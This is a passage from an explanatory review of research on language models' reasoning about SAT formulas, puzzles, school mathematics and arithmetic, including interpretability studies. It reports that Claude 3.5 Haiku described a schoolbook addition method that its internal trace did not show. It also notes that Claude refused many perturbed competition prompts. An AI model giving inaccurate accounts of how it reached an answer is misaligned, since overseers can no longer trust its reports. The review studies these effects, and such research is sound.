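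The relabelling test gives a clearer result. Verma took five pigeonhole formulas, smaller versions of the one with 21 pigeons and 20 holes, and wrote each in its standard form and 15 others. He relabelled and shuffled these others much as Gent and Walsh had rewritten their week-long formula. The rewritten formulas have the same answer and equally short proofs. Llama 3.3 got all five standard versions right but only about 7% of the rewritten ones. Llama 4 got none of the standard versions right and about 7% of the rewritten ones.

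The most likely explanation for Llama 3.3's drop is that it recognised the usual way of writing a pigeonhole formula. Verma also tested satisfiable formulas that look like pigeonhole formulas, and Llama 3.3 misclassified 19% of them as unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random formulas of the same size and density. This fits the explanation, but the difference was below the threshold Verma had set for claiming recognition, and five base formulas is a very small sample.

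None of the three models was a reasoning model. Verma separately measured how much one reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, wrote on each formula. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it typically wrote more on ladders than on expanders. It also reached the limit on every dense random formula for which it gave a verdict, although these are the easiest of the unsatisfiable formulas for Glucose. On larger formulas with twice the limit, it wrote slightly more on expanders, but chance could explain the difference. So the number of conflicts a solver meets is a poor guide to how these models perform on small formulas. It is an open question whether that number predicts anything about stronger models on formulas with 60 variables, where the solver contrast is large.

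### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known difficulty sweep used puzzles instead of formulas. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on four puzzles of adjustable size:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
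- **Checker jumping.** Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River crossing.** Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the moves. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, even though most were far below their token limits. Including the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

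Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by the language model Claude Opus. The clearest error was in the river puzzle, which has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The researchers had tested such cases and counted them as failures. They removed these cases from a revised version and answered that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

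Lawsen's second objection was that the full list of moves for a large tower exceeds the models' output limits. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the moves for at most 12 disks. This is true, and the revised version leaves out larger towers. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the full list takes at most about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggested that they were choosing to stop, and cited a transcript in which a model wrote that it would stop to keep the answer short. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Their reply is more convincing, because a decision to stop would produce an incomplete list, not an illegal move.

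Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote one correctly, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data. Writing the program and listing the moves test different abilities, since someone can know the rule for the Tower of Hanoi and still slip while writing out 255 moves.

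A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden change in ability, either. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of a flawless shortest solution is *p* to the power 2ⁿ − 1:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
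| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% |

A model with 99% accuracy per move would seem to collapse at about eight disks. A first error around move 40 would fit an error rate of 2.5% per move, and one around move 100 would fit a rate of 1%. Lawsen gives a similar formula but warns against relying on it, because models may adapt to their own limitations. The error rate clearly wasn't constant in practice, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. Still, the calculation shows that a sharp drop in the success rate as disks are added is weak evidence of a barrier, because each extra disk doubles the length of the answer.

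The puzzles were also less novel than generated puzzles usually are. The standard Tower of Hanoi has only one instance for each number of disks, so the 25 samples at each size were all attempts at the same instance. Lawsen pointed out that the Blocks World prompt asked for a solution with the fewest possible moves, which is NP-hard to find, while the simulator accepted any valid solution.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, retested two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers, they asked for a few Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the position the model had reached. Success still fell as disks were added, and the model struggled at around eight. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling from four disks. The pair seldom broke the rules but often moved the same disks back and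 forth without finishing.

Restricting the river puzzle test to solvable cases completely changed the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large case has a simple solution in which one pair stays with the boat and ferries the other pairs over one by one. Every actor is always with their own agent, and the solution takes 197 crossings. The small cases have no such routine, so the solver must search among a few safe moves. Ranking these cases by the number of pairs would therefore put them in the wrong order of difficulty.

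The river-crossing puzzle had seemed the Apple study's best evidence, because the models failed on a short, solvable task. Gemini 2.5 Pro later had little difficulty with two-person boats, where earlier models had failed at three pairs. The Tower of Hanoi failures persisted longer, but they are stronger evidence about listing many moves without error than about finding solutions.

### Newer models

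*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) extended the sweep to 101 models and 44 generated tasks. Accuracy again dropped sharply on some tasks as the problems got larger. Many models solved 80% to 90% of 4×4 Sudoku puzzles but fewer than 10% of 9×9 ones. On puzzles where letters stand for digits in a sum, however, the open model GPT-OSS improved from 78% to 90% as the words got longer, possibly because longer words give more clues.

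Srivastava and colleagues label the benchmark's hard tasks "NP-complete", but one of them, finding the order of multiplying a chain of matrices that takes the fewest operations, has a standard polynomial-time method, which they use to check the answers. Their SAT formulas have at most eight variables, so each has at most 256 possible assignments. A low score on these tasks therefore shows that a model makes mistakes on small problems, not that it has reached the limits of computation.

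How much a model writes before answering can matter more than which model it is. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in three modes on difficult logic-grid puzzles, where the solver must work out from clues who owns what. It solved 24.4% in its standard mode, 35.4% when asked to reason step by step, and 73.2% in its thinking mode. On scheduling nurses' shifts, it scored 15.8%, 51.0% and 86.0% in the same three modes. In thinking mode it also found an optimal schedule for 77% of job-scheduling problems and got within 5% of the optimum on 90%. Many reports leave out which mode was used, though the mode determines whether a claim that GPT-5.4 can't solve these puzzles is roughly right or badly wrong.

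*Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) varies the complexity class by pairing 12 NP-complete problems with related problems that have polynomial-time methods, such as colouring a network with three colours and colouring it with two. Each of 12 models wrote one Python program per problem, which the researchers ran on test cases. Every model did worse on the NP-complete problems. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 68.4% on the NP-complete problems and 94.4% on the polynomial ones, including 76.9% on 3-SAT and 97.4% on 2-SAT.

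The failures suggest that faulty code, more than NP-hardness, stopped these models. If the programs had been correct but slow, many would have run out of time. But the largest group of failures was runtime errors, and nearly half of those came from malformed or incomplete code. Such code accounts for about a fifth of all failures on the NP-complete problems, which may mean that some models ran out of tokens, as Lawsen had suspected in the Hanoi puzzle.

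Sayeedi and colleagues also gave the programs ten times as long to run, which raised accuracy on the NP-complete problems only from 28.5% to 31.9%. They took this as evidence that time was not the main obstacle. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a program that tries all 2ⁿ assignments can handle only about three more variables in ten times as much time. A slow program could therefore easily exceed both time limits.

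Class also explains only part of the pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap between the paired problems ranged from 3.5 points on colouring the links of a network to 48.7 on an exact-cover problem. Wording mattered about as much. Before the test, another language model repeatedly rewrote each problem, often as a story, until a panel of four models failed on it or the rewriting reached a limit. The rewriting was meant to preserve the answers, but it lowered accuracy by 29.6 points on the polynomial problems and 19.5 on the NP-complete ones.

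Like any search for failures, this process would also tend to collect faulty problems. Human checkers found that 20 of 480 sampled versions were unfaithful to the original, and the researchers removed those. If the unchecked versions have the same fault rate, about 70 of the 2,114 left after the removal are faulty.

### When a model may call a solver

Most of the tests above forbid or don't mention tools, but a language model that can run code can often replace its own reasoning with a program's. Srivastava and colleagues measured the effect on their hard tasks:

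| Model | No tools | Code execution | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.4% | 62.8% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 22.3% | 48.7% | 69.8% |

The largest model led the smallest by 28 points without tools but by only two with all tools. Ranking the three models by their all-tools scores would therefore give almost no information about how well they reason unaided.

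Tools help less when the difficult part is deciding what to compute. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) gave models a program for algebra and other exact mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8's solve rate rose from 66.2% to 73.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 66.9% to 69.9%. With the program, Gemini solved seven problems it had previously missed but missed three it had previously solved.

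Shojaee and colleagues defend a ban on tools by comparing their test to a mathematics exam. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands integration, so using software to get the answer defeats the exam's purpose. The researchers also argue that a model which can't follow a sequence of steps reliably can't be trusted to write complex code. The results for GPT-5-nano count against this last argument, since a model can be poor at carrying out steps but good at handing them to a computer. Srivastava and colleagues take the opposite view, that recognising when to compute is an important part of solving problems. Engineers, for example, use calculators and aren't usually judged on their mental arithmetic.

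Whether a model should be tested with tools depends on the claim being evaluated. A company that wants correct timetables should test the model with every tool it will have when deployed. A psychologist or computer scientist who wants to know what the network itself can do has to remove the tools and make sure the provider's system isn't secretly running code. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that some commercial models may do this.

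When a language model has access to a solver, varying the difficulty of the formulas mostly tests the solver. Hazra and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo translate the diners' preferences into a logical formula and pass it to MiniSAT, a standard solver. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% at every density, and the dip near the transition disappeared. GPT-4 Turbo should not be credited with solving 3-SAT, just as the slime mould should not be credited with the distances stored in the computer beside it. GPT-4 Turbo only translated the preferences, and Hazra and colleagues note that a simple parser could have done this because the preferences followed a fixed template.

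A fair test of the combined system would therefore include a version without the language model, much as Xia and colleagues replaced a neural heatmap with a formula. If a parser and a solver do just as well, the test contains nothing that needs a language model. To find out what the model adds, researchers should vary how hard it is to turn the question into a formula, for example by leaving a rule implicit or describing the same constraint in two ways, while keeping the formula easy enough for the solver.

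## Language models on matched pairs and altered questions

A difficulty sweep compares formulas that differ in many ways at once. Researchers have also tried changing only one thing. They can edit an instance so that the correct answer flips, reword it while keeping the answer or the method the same, or keep the problem but draw its instances differently.

### Pairs with opposite answers

A matched pair consists of two nearly identical instances with opposite correct answers. For example, the formula with the clauses "A or B", "not A or B" and "not B" has no solution, but changing the last clause to "B" gives it one.

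In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Leizhen Zhang, Shuhan Chen and Sheng Chen switched to matched pairs after a sweep across formula densities gave misleading scores. Their study covered 12 models. The sweep used 320 random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models answered "satisfiable" nearly every time, so their accuracy was high at the lowest density and close to zero at densities of 5 and above. Their average accuracy would therefore have depended mainly on the densities chosen.

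To make the pairs, they generated formulas with 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable and kept only the unsatisfiable ones. They then looked for an edit that would make each formula satisfiable. They tried flipping one literal (from "A" to "not A", say), then replacing one literal with another variable, then deleting a clause, and stopped when the solver MiniSat found a solution. This gave 70 pairs at each size. They scored the models by the Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR):

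ADR = (pairs with both answers right) / (all pairs).

A model that always answers "satisfiable" has an accuracy of 50% and an ADR of 0. A model that ignores the formula and answers "satisfiable" with probability *q* gets both answers in a pair right with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 0.25.

Models without reasoning training typically had an ADR below 0.2 at 25 variables, which is worse than tossing a coin. A model can score this low without having the logic backwards, because a guesser who answers "satisfiable" 90% of the time scores only 0.09. Among guessers, a higher ADR just means more evenly balanced guesses, so we can learn little about models' reasoning by ranking them on scores in this range.

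GPT-5 did best, with an ADR of 0.79 at 25 variables. At 50 variables it scored 0.35, but only about a fifth of its runs finished within the time limit. If unfinished runs had counted as wrong, the ADR could not have been much above 0.2, so the 0.35 must describe only the pairs that GPT-5 finished. If the researchers tried all 70 pairs, it got about five right out of 14, and the true rate for such pairs could be anywhere from 13% to 65%. The pairs it finished were probably the easier ones. GPT-5 clearly did worse at 50 variables, but mostly because it ran out of time, and the test doesn't show how it would have done with more.

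On pairs of 2-SAT formulas, GPT-5 still did well at 50 variables, while Claude Opus 4 failed on nearly all pairs with more than 10 variables. Formulas near the 2-SAT threshold are much shorter than 3-SAT formulas with the same number of variables, so length may partly explain the contrast with GPT-5's 3-SAT results.

ADR is also lower than accuracy for a purely arithmetical reason, because it requires both answers in a pair to be right. A model that gets each answer right 77% of the time, independently, gets both right 59% of the time. On paired graph-colouring problems, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77% and an ADR of 0.60, so the two figures describe the same performance, although the researchers took the difference as a sign that ordinary metrics overstate reasoning ability. ADR is most useful for catching one-sided guessing, but reporting accuracy separately for satisfiable and unsatisfiable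 formulas would catch that too.

### Cues that survive pairing

Zhang, Chen and Chen say that paired formulas "eliminate superficial statistical cues". This is true of any cue that is the same in both formulas, because a fixed rule that uses only that cue gives both the same answer and so never gets both right. For example, flipping a literal leaves the number of clauses unchanged, so a rule based on clause density fails on every pair made that way.

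Matched pairs can still contain a cue that changes with the edit. With 50 variables and densities from 3.5 to 4 in steps of 0.1, every original formula has a multiple of five clauses, from 175 to 200. Deleting a clause leaves a number ending in 4 or 9. Answering "satisfiable" whenever the number of clauses is not a multiple of five, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise, would therefore get every pair made by deletion right. The tested models are very unlikely to have used this rule, but a network trained on thousands of such pairs might well learn it.

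Every edit started from an unsatisfiable formula, so any trace of editing is evidence that the formula is satisfiable. Researchers could avoid this weakness by leaving out deletions and starting half of the pairs from satisfiable formulas. They could also check that a simple program trained on counts of clauses and literals does no better than guessing.

A system can score high on well-made pairs without having a general method. NeuroSAT did well on pairs that differed only in their last clause, but it failed under adversarial attack.

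### Translating a formula into another problem

A solver that understands a problem should also recognise it in another form. Zhang, Chen and Chen tested this by translating their paired formulas into Vertex Cover, the problem of deciding whether at most *k* points in a network can together touch every link. In the textbook translation, each variable becomes two linked points, one for true and one for false. Each clause becomes a triangle whose corners are linked to the clause's literals. The network has a small enough cover exactly when the formula has a solution.

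Across all models, the answers to a formula and its Vertex Cover version agreed 75.3% of the time. The researchers also translated the formulas into a three-dimensional packing problem, and agreement was 80.2%. They concluded that SAT is a good probe of reasoning because models have similar strengths and weaknesses on equivalent problems.

Agreement is weak evidence for this, because a model that nearly always answers "yes" will usually give matching answers regardless of the question. If a model answers "yes" at random 85% of the time in both forms, its answers will match about 75% of the time.

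GPT-5's scores are more informative. At 25 variables, its ADR fell from 0.79 on formulas to about 0.27 on Vertex Cover, hardly better than random guessing. Whatever method GPT-5 used on formulas did not work reliably on the equivalent networks. However, the textbook translation turns a formula with 25 variables and 90 clauses into a network with 320 points and 565 links, so the longer input may have caused some of the drop. A fairer comparison would use formulas and networks of similar length, each with its own answer key.

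### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test with altered wording used school mathematics. GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,500 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Because it is popular, copies of its test questions may have entered models' training data, a problem known as contamination.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the 5,000 new questions to 25 models. In another test, NoOp, they added statements that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

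| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning.

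The drops in the middle column may be no larger than chance would produce. With only 100 original questions, a model that scores 85% could easily have a true accuracy seven points higher or lower. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model separately and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25. Three did significantly worse on the new questions, and one, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better.

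Two of those four results look unreliable. In the published table, Llama 3 8B and Gemma-7b have exactly the same average and spread on the new questions as their instruction-tuned versions, although on the original questions the two Llama versions differ by 13 points and the two Gemma versions by 17. Separate runs would be unlikely to match exactly, so the table probably contains a copying error.

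The new questions may also have been harder. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original question had a total of 62 toys, but the new versions have totals between 100 and 500. An ICLR Blogposts article estimated that, even with perfect reasoning, the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of doing this question's arithmetic correctly from 86.6% to 82.1%. Its overall accuracy fell by 5.9 points.

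A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real if the test was too small to detect it. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) used a more suitable method, which accounts for the template that each original question shares with its 50 variants. Performance changed significantly for eight of 20 open models, but the effect disappeared in four of the eight after they accounted for the larger numbers. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only two models for which they found no explanation other than the repetition of learned patterns.

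Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted in an appendix that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but thought that extensive testing added little to their main point. Such testing matters a good deal here, because an effect confined to a few small models cannot support a conclusion about language models in general.

### Irrelevant statements and newer models

The NoOp drops are far too large to be due to chance, and ICLR Blogposts confirmed that they were significant for every model. But the added statements may still have been relevant. Someone who mentions that five kiwis are small may want them left out, and a model trained to be helpful might interpret the question that way.

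*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new distracting statements. With all 945, accuracy dropped about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which statements were truly irrelevant and kept 117. With only those, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which was indistinguishable from no change.

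This is good evidence that current models can ignore a clearly irrelevant number, but the filter makes the test easier than it seems. It keeps only statements that one language model classifies as irrelevant, and other models will tend to classify those the same way. Claude Opus served as a second judge, and the two often disagreed. One kept 12% of the statements and the other 36%, but the drop disappeared with either judge. People would presumably disagree about the kiwi question much less than the judges and the models did. Giving the unfiltered questions to schoolchildren would show how many of the models' "mistakes" people also make.

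Results on harder mathematics are less uniform. The *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 mechanical changes to the text of problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. The leading models mostly kept their accuracy, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight reasoning models had average accuracy drops of up to 54%. Scrambled text is also harder to read, so a useful control would be to ask each model to restore the original wording. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models were less accurate on altered versions of some olympiad problems. These are selected examples, so they show that such failures occur but not how common they are.

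Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, altered the reasoning in logic puzzles but kept the answers the same. They translated each puzzle into symbols, swapped an operator (turning "left of" into "right of", for instance), and used a solver to confirm that the answer had not changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reworded the sentence to match. On one set of puzzles, the accuracy of the open model Gemma3-27B stayed between 84% and 86% through four such edits.

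The average stayed steady even though many answers changed, because some went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right. Thatikonda and colleagues take this as a sign that the models, all fairly small, don't reliably follow the logic. But a changed puzzle can be easier or harder than the original, and a model may change its answer even when the same question is trivially reworded. The flips are informative only if they happen more often than they do after harmless changes, such as replacing one name with another.

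### Two samplers for the same problem

The tests above all started from existing questions. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) instead changed how they generated problems. Each problem consisted of facts about a person called Alice, rules such as "if smart and cautious, then sad", and a statement that either followed from them or did not. A short program can solve any such problem by repeatedly applying every rule whose conditions it has already established, until nothing new follows.

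They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to answer without writing out any steps. They first proved that BERT was large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand so that it applied the rules repeatedly. This version got every problem right. They then tested whether BERT would learn a similar method from examples.

One sampler, Rule-Priority, picked facts and rules at random and then computed which statements followed. The other, Label-Priority, marked each statement true or false at random and then picked facts and rules consistent with those labels. Either sampler could produce any problem in the collection, but with different probabilities. The table gives accuracy by the number of reasoning steps needed.

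| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

A network trained on both samplers together scored high on both, but its accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when Label-Priority was changed slightly. So a network can score almost perfectly on new instances from a source that covers the entire problem and still lack a method for solving it.

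Zhang and colleagues identified the number of rules as one of the shortcuts. Adding a rule can never stop a statement from following, so statements are more likely to follow when there are more rules. Under Rule-Priority, about half of the statements followed in problems with 38 rules, compared with 93% in problems with 80. The researchers discarded examples until the number of rules no longer predicted the answer in problems with up to 80 rules. A network trained on the remaining data scored 68.1% on six-step Label-Priority problems, up from 57.3%, which is strong evidence that the shortcut had been lowering the score.

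Removing every shortcut is impractical. To balance the number of rules, the researchers had to generate ten examples for every one they kept. Balancing three cues at once would have required at least 56 for every one kept, and there are many more cues, some too complicated for anyone to think of. The link between rules and answers will appear under almost any natural sampler because it comes from logic itself, unlike the rounding error that made some TSP instances easy. *RobustLR* (2022), a later benchmark, modifies Label-Priority to weaken such cues and uses negation to control how many statements are true and how many are false.

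The researchers' conclusion that BERT "has not learned to reason" is too broad for the first network in the table. That network correctly answered 99.3% of two-step problems from the unfamiliar sampler, which suggests a method that works for short chains of reasoning and fails on long ones. The conclusion fits the Label-Priority network much better, because that network's accuracy was close to chance after only two steps. The results also don't settle what happens when a model writes out its steps, as current reasoning models do.

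### Remembered answers and learned shortcuts

BERT's high scores can't be due to contamination, because the test problems were new. The opposite failure, where a model has memorised a particular item, appears most clearly with famous puzzles. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 well-known riddles. The new versions had different answers and were often much easier than the originals. Such a version might give the farmer with the wolf, the goat and the cabbage a boat with room for everything. The leading models, from 2024 and early 2025, were nearly perfect on the originals but often gave the famous solution to the altered versions, on which people did better. Models are most likely to have memorised famous riddles, so the failure rate on them is weak evidence about ordinary questions.

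Altered tests differ in which of these two faults they can reveal:

| Change to the test | Remembered answers | Learned shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| New instances from the same source | Revealed | Hidden |
| New wording, same answer | Revealed only if recall depends on the wording | Revealed only if the shortcut depends on the wording |
| Small edit that flips the answer | Revealed | Revealed if the edit leaves the cue unchanged |
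| New instances from a different sampler | Revealed | Revealed if the cue predicts differently there |

A drop under a new sampler could therefore come from memorised test items or from a shortcut. To tell them apart, researchers can test the system on new instances from the old source. If accuracy drops there, the system had probably memorised test items. If accuracy drops only under the new sampler, a shortcut is more likely, provided that the new sampler's instances aren't harder. Verma's relabelled pigeonhole formulas met this condition, because their proofs were as short as before.

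For school mathematics, the first step is to write new questions in the style of GSM8K and compare scores. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) cites studies that ran such tests and attributed part of the drop on new questions to memorisation. GSM-Symbolic separates memorisation from difficulty less cleanly because its numbers are larger than the originals. Drawing the new numbers from ranges centred on the original values would largely fix this.

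Altered questions also become a weaker test once models may have trained on them. Apple published GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 main questions in 2024, so any model trained since then may have seen them, including the Claude models in the 2026 rerun. New numbers would stop a model from reciting the answers, but it could still have learned how to solve each of the 100 templates. Only questions built on new templates would test whether it can work out a method.

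## Evidence from reasoning traces and internal mechanisms

New templates would give researchers more answers to mark, but different methods can produce the same answers. On a ring of flowers, a bee that follows the nearest-neighbour rule takes the same route as one that compares every possible tour. Researchers can use a transfer test to tell these two bees apart, but the test can only rule out methods that someone has thought of. However many instances a system has passed, some other method would give the same answers on all of them and fail elsewhere.

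Even testing a system on every instance would not show which method it uses. For example, there are only 12,769 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112, so a researcher can check every sum a network gives for them. A perfect score would show that the network adds these numbers correctly, but not whether it calculates the sums or looks them up in a stored table. To find out, researchers can read every value inside the network and change any of them to see what happens, an approach called mechanistic interpretability.

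### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The trained network worked as follows:

1. It turns each number *a* into the angle 2π*ka*/113, stored as a sine and a cosine, where *k* is a fixed whole number called a frequency.
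2. It combines the sines and cosines for *a* and *b* to get those of the two angles' sum, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which equals 1 when *c* is right.
4. It adds up these values for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and picks the answer with the highest total.

Because 120 and 7 are the same point on the circle, no separate step is needed to compute the remainder. Using several frequencies separates the right answer from wrong ones. At frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. When the scores from all five frequencies are added with equal weight, that wrong answer gets 1.40 and the right one gets 5.

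Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by changing the network. They replaced 433 of its 512 neurons (units that each output one number) with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's error score, while removing everything except those five cut it by 70%. This is strong evidence against a stored table, which would probably have been spread across all the frequencies. The algorithm had also formed gradually during training, before performance on new pairs improved.

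Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues later checked the account stage by stage and found no mismatches (*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, 2024). For the middle stage, however, they had to treat internal states as equal whenever the states had the same effect on the output. When they compared rounded values instead, the states never matched.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that similar networks often learn to do the same task with a different algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Changing a network's width could switch it abruptly from one algorithm to the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a more abstract algorithm that covers these variations. Whether two networks use the same method therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

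### Many partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a less tidy mechanism in four general language models, including Llama 3 8B. They used short questions such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model mattered, they ran it on another question, such as "21 + 17 =", copied the output of one part, and inserted it into the original run. The part mattered if this made the answer 158 less likely and 38 more likely.

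The parts identified in Llama 3 8B accounted for 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to keep performance high.

Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of those answers. Others responded to features of a single number, such as whether it was even. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind and called the collection a "bag of heuristics". Such rules can combine to pick out a precise answer. For example, a rule favouring 150 to 159 and another favouring numbers that end in 8 would single out 158.

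The researchers then disabled all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on questions the rule covered fell by an average of 29%, from a starting average of 95%, and usually fell less on other questions. The model still got many of the covered questions right because other rules supported the same answers. Disabling neurons from several rules that applied to a question lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number from unrelated rules.

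These tests show that the neurons help to produce the answers, but they are weaker evidence about the rules than Nanda and colleagues' replacements were. The 96% describes parts of the model, not the rules the researchers assigned to them. A neuron counted as following a rule if the questions that most activated it overlapped with the rule's questions by more than 60%. Disabling that neuron also removes anything else it does. A stricter test would replace the neurons with the written rules and check whether the model still did the arithmetic correctly.

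The result may also depend on how these models represent numbers. Llama 3 8B represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes it hard for the model to work digit by digit as people do. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that findings still conflict on whether language models do arithmetic by heuristics or by more structured methods.

### What Claude said it had done

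In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They reported in Transformer Circuits Thread that the model used two paths at once. One path estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other used only the last digits, applying a stored rule that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95.

When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model gave the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The trace showed nothing like this. According to the researchers, the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's account of how it solved a problem is therefore poor evidence of how it did so.

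The last-digit rule for 6 and 9 applied to more than one sum. It was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which required working out the year, 1995. Replacing it with the rule for 9 and 9 changed the year to 1998. But these traces are incomplete, since the method doesn't show what determines which earlier words a model draws information from.

### Algorithms that stop at a certain size

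An algorithm inside a network may work only on small instances. Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer on 2-SAT formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it classified 99.76% of new ones correctly. Its first layer grouped the literals into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons responded to formulas that particular assignments satisfied, and one strongly active neuron was enough to produce the answer "satisfiable". The network was checking all 32 possible assignments of five variables. Brute force is correct in principle for any formula, but a formula with 50 variables has over a million billion assignments, far too many for 34 neurons. Ordinary 2-SAT programs solve formulas of that size easily.

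The researchers tested two descriptions of what the 34 neurons did by substituting each for the real neurons. The simpler description changed the network's answer on at most 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the detailed one. But the simpler description was worse at predicting which neurons would be active, with errors on up to 31% of formulas, compared with 18%. So an explanation can reproduce a network's answers closely and still be wrong about how the network gets them.

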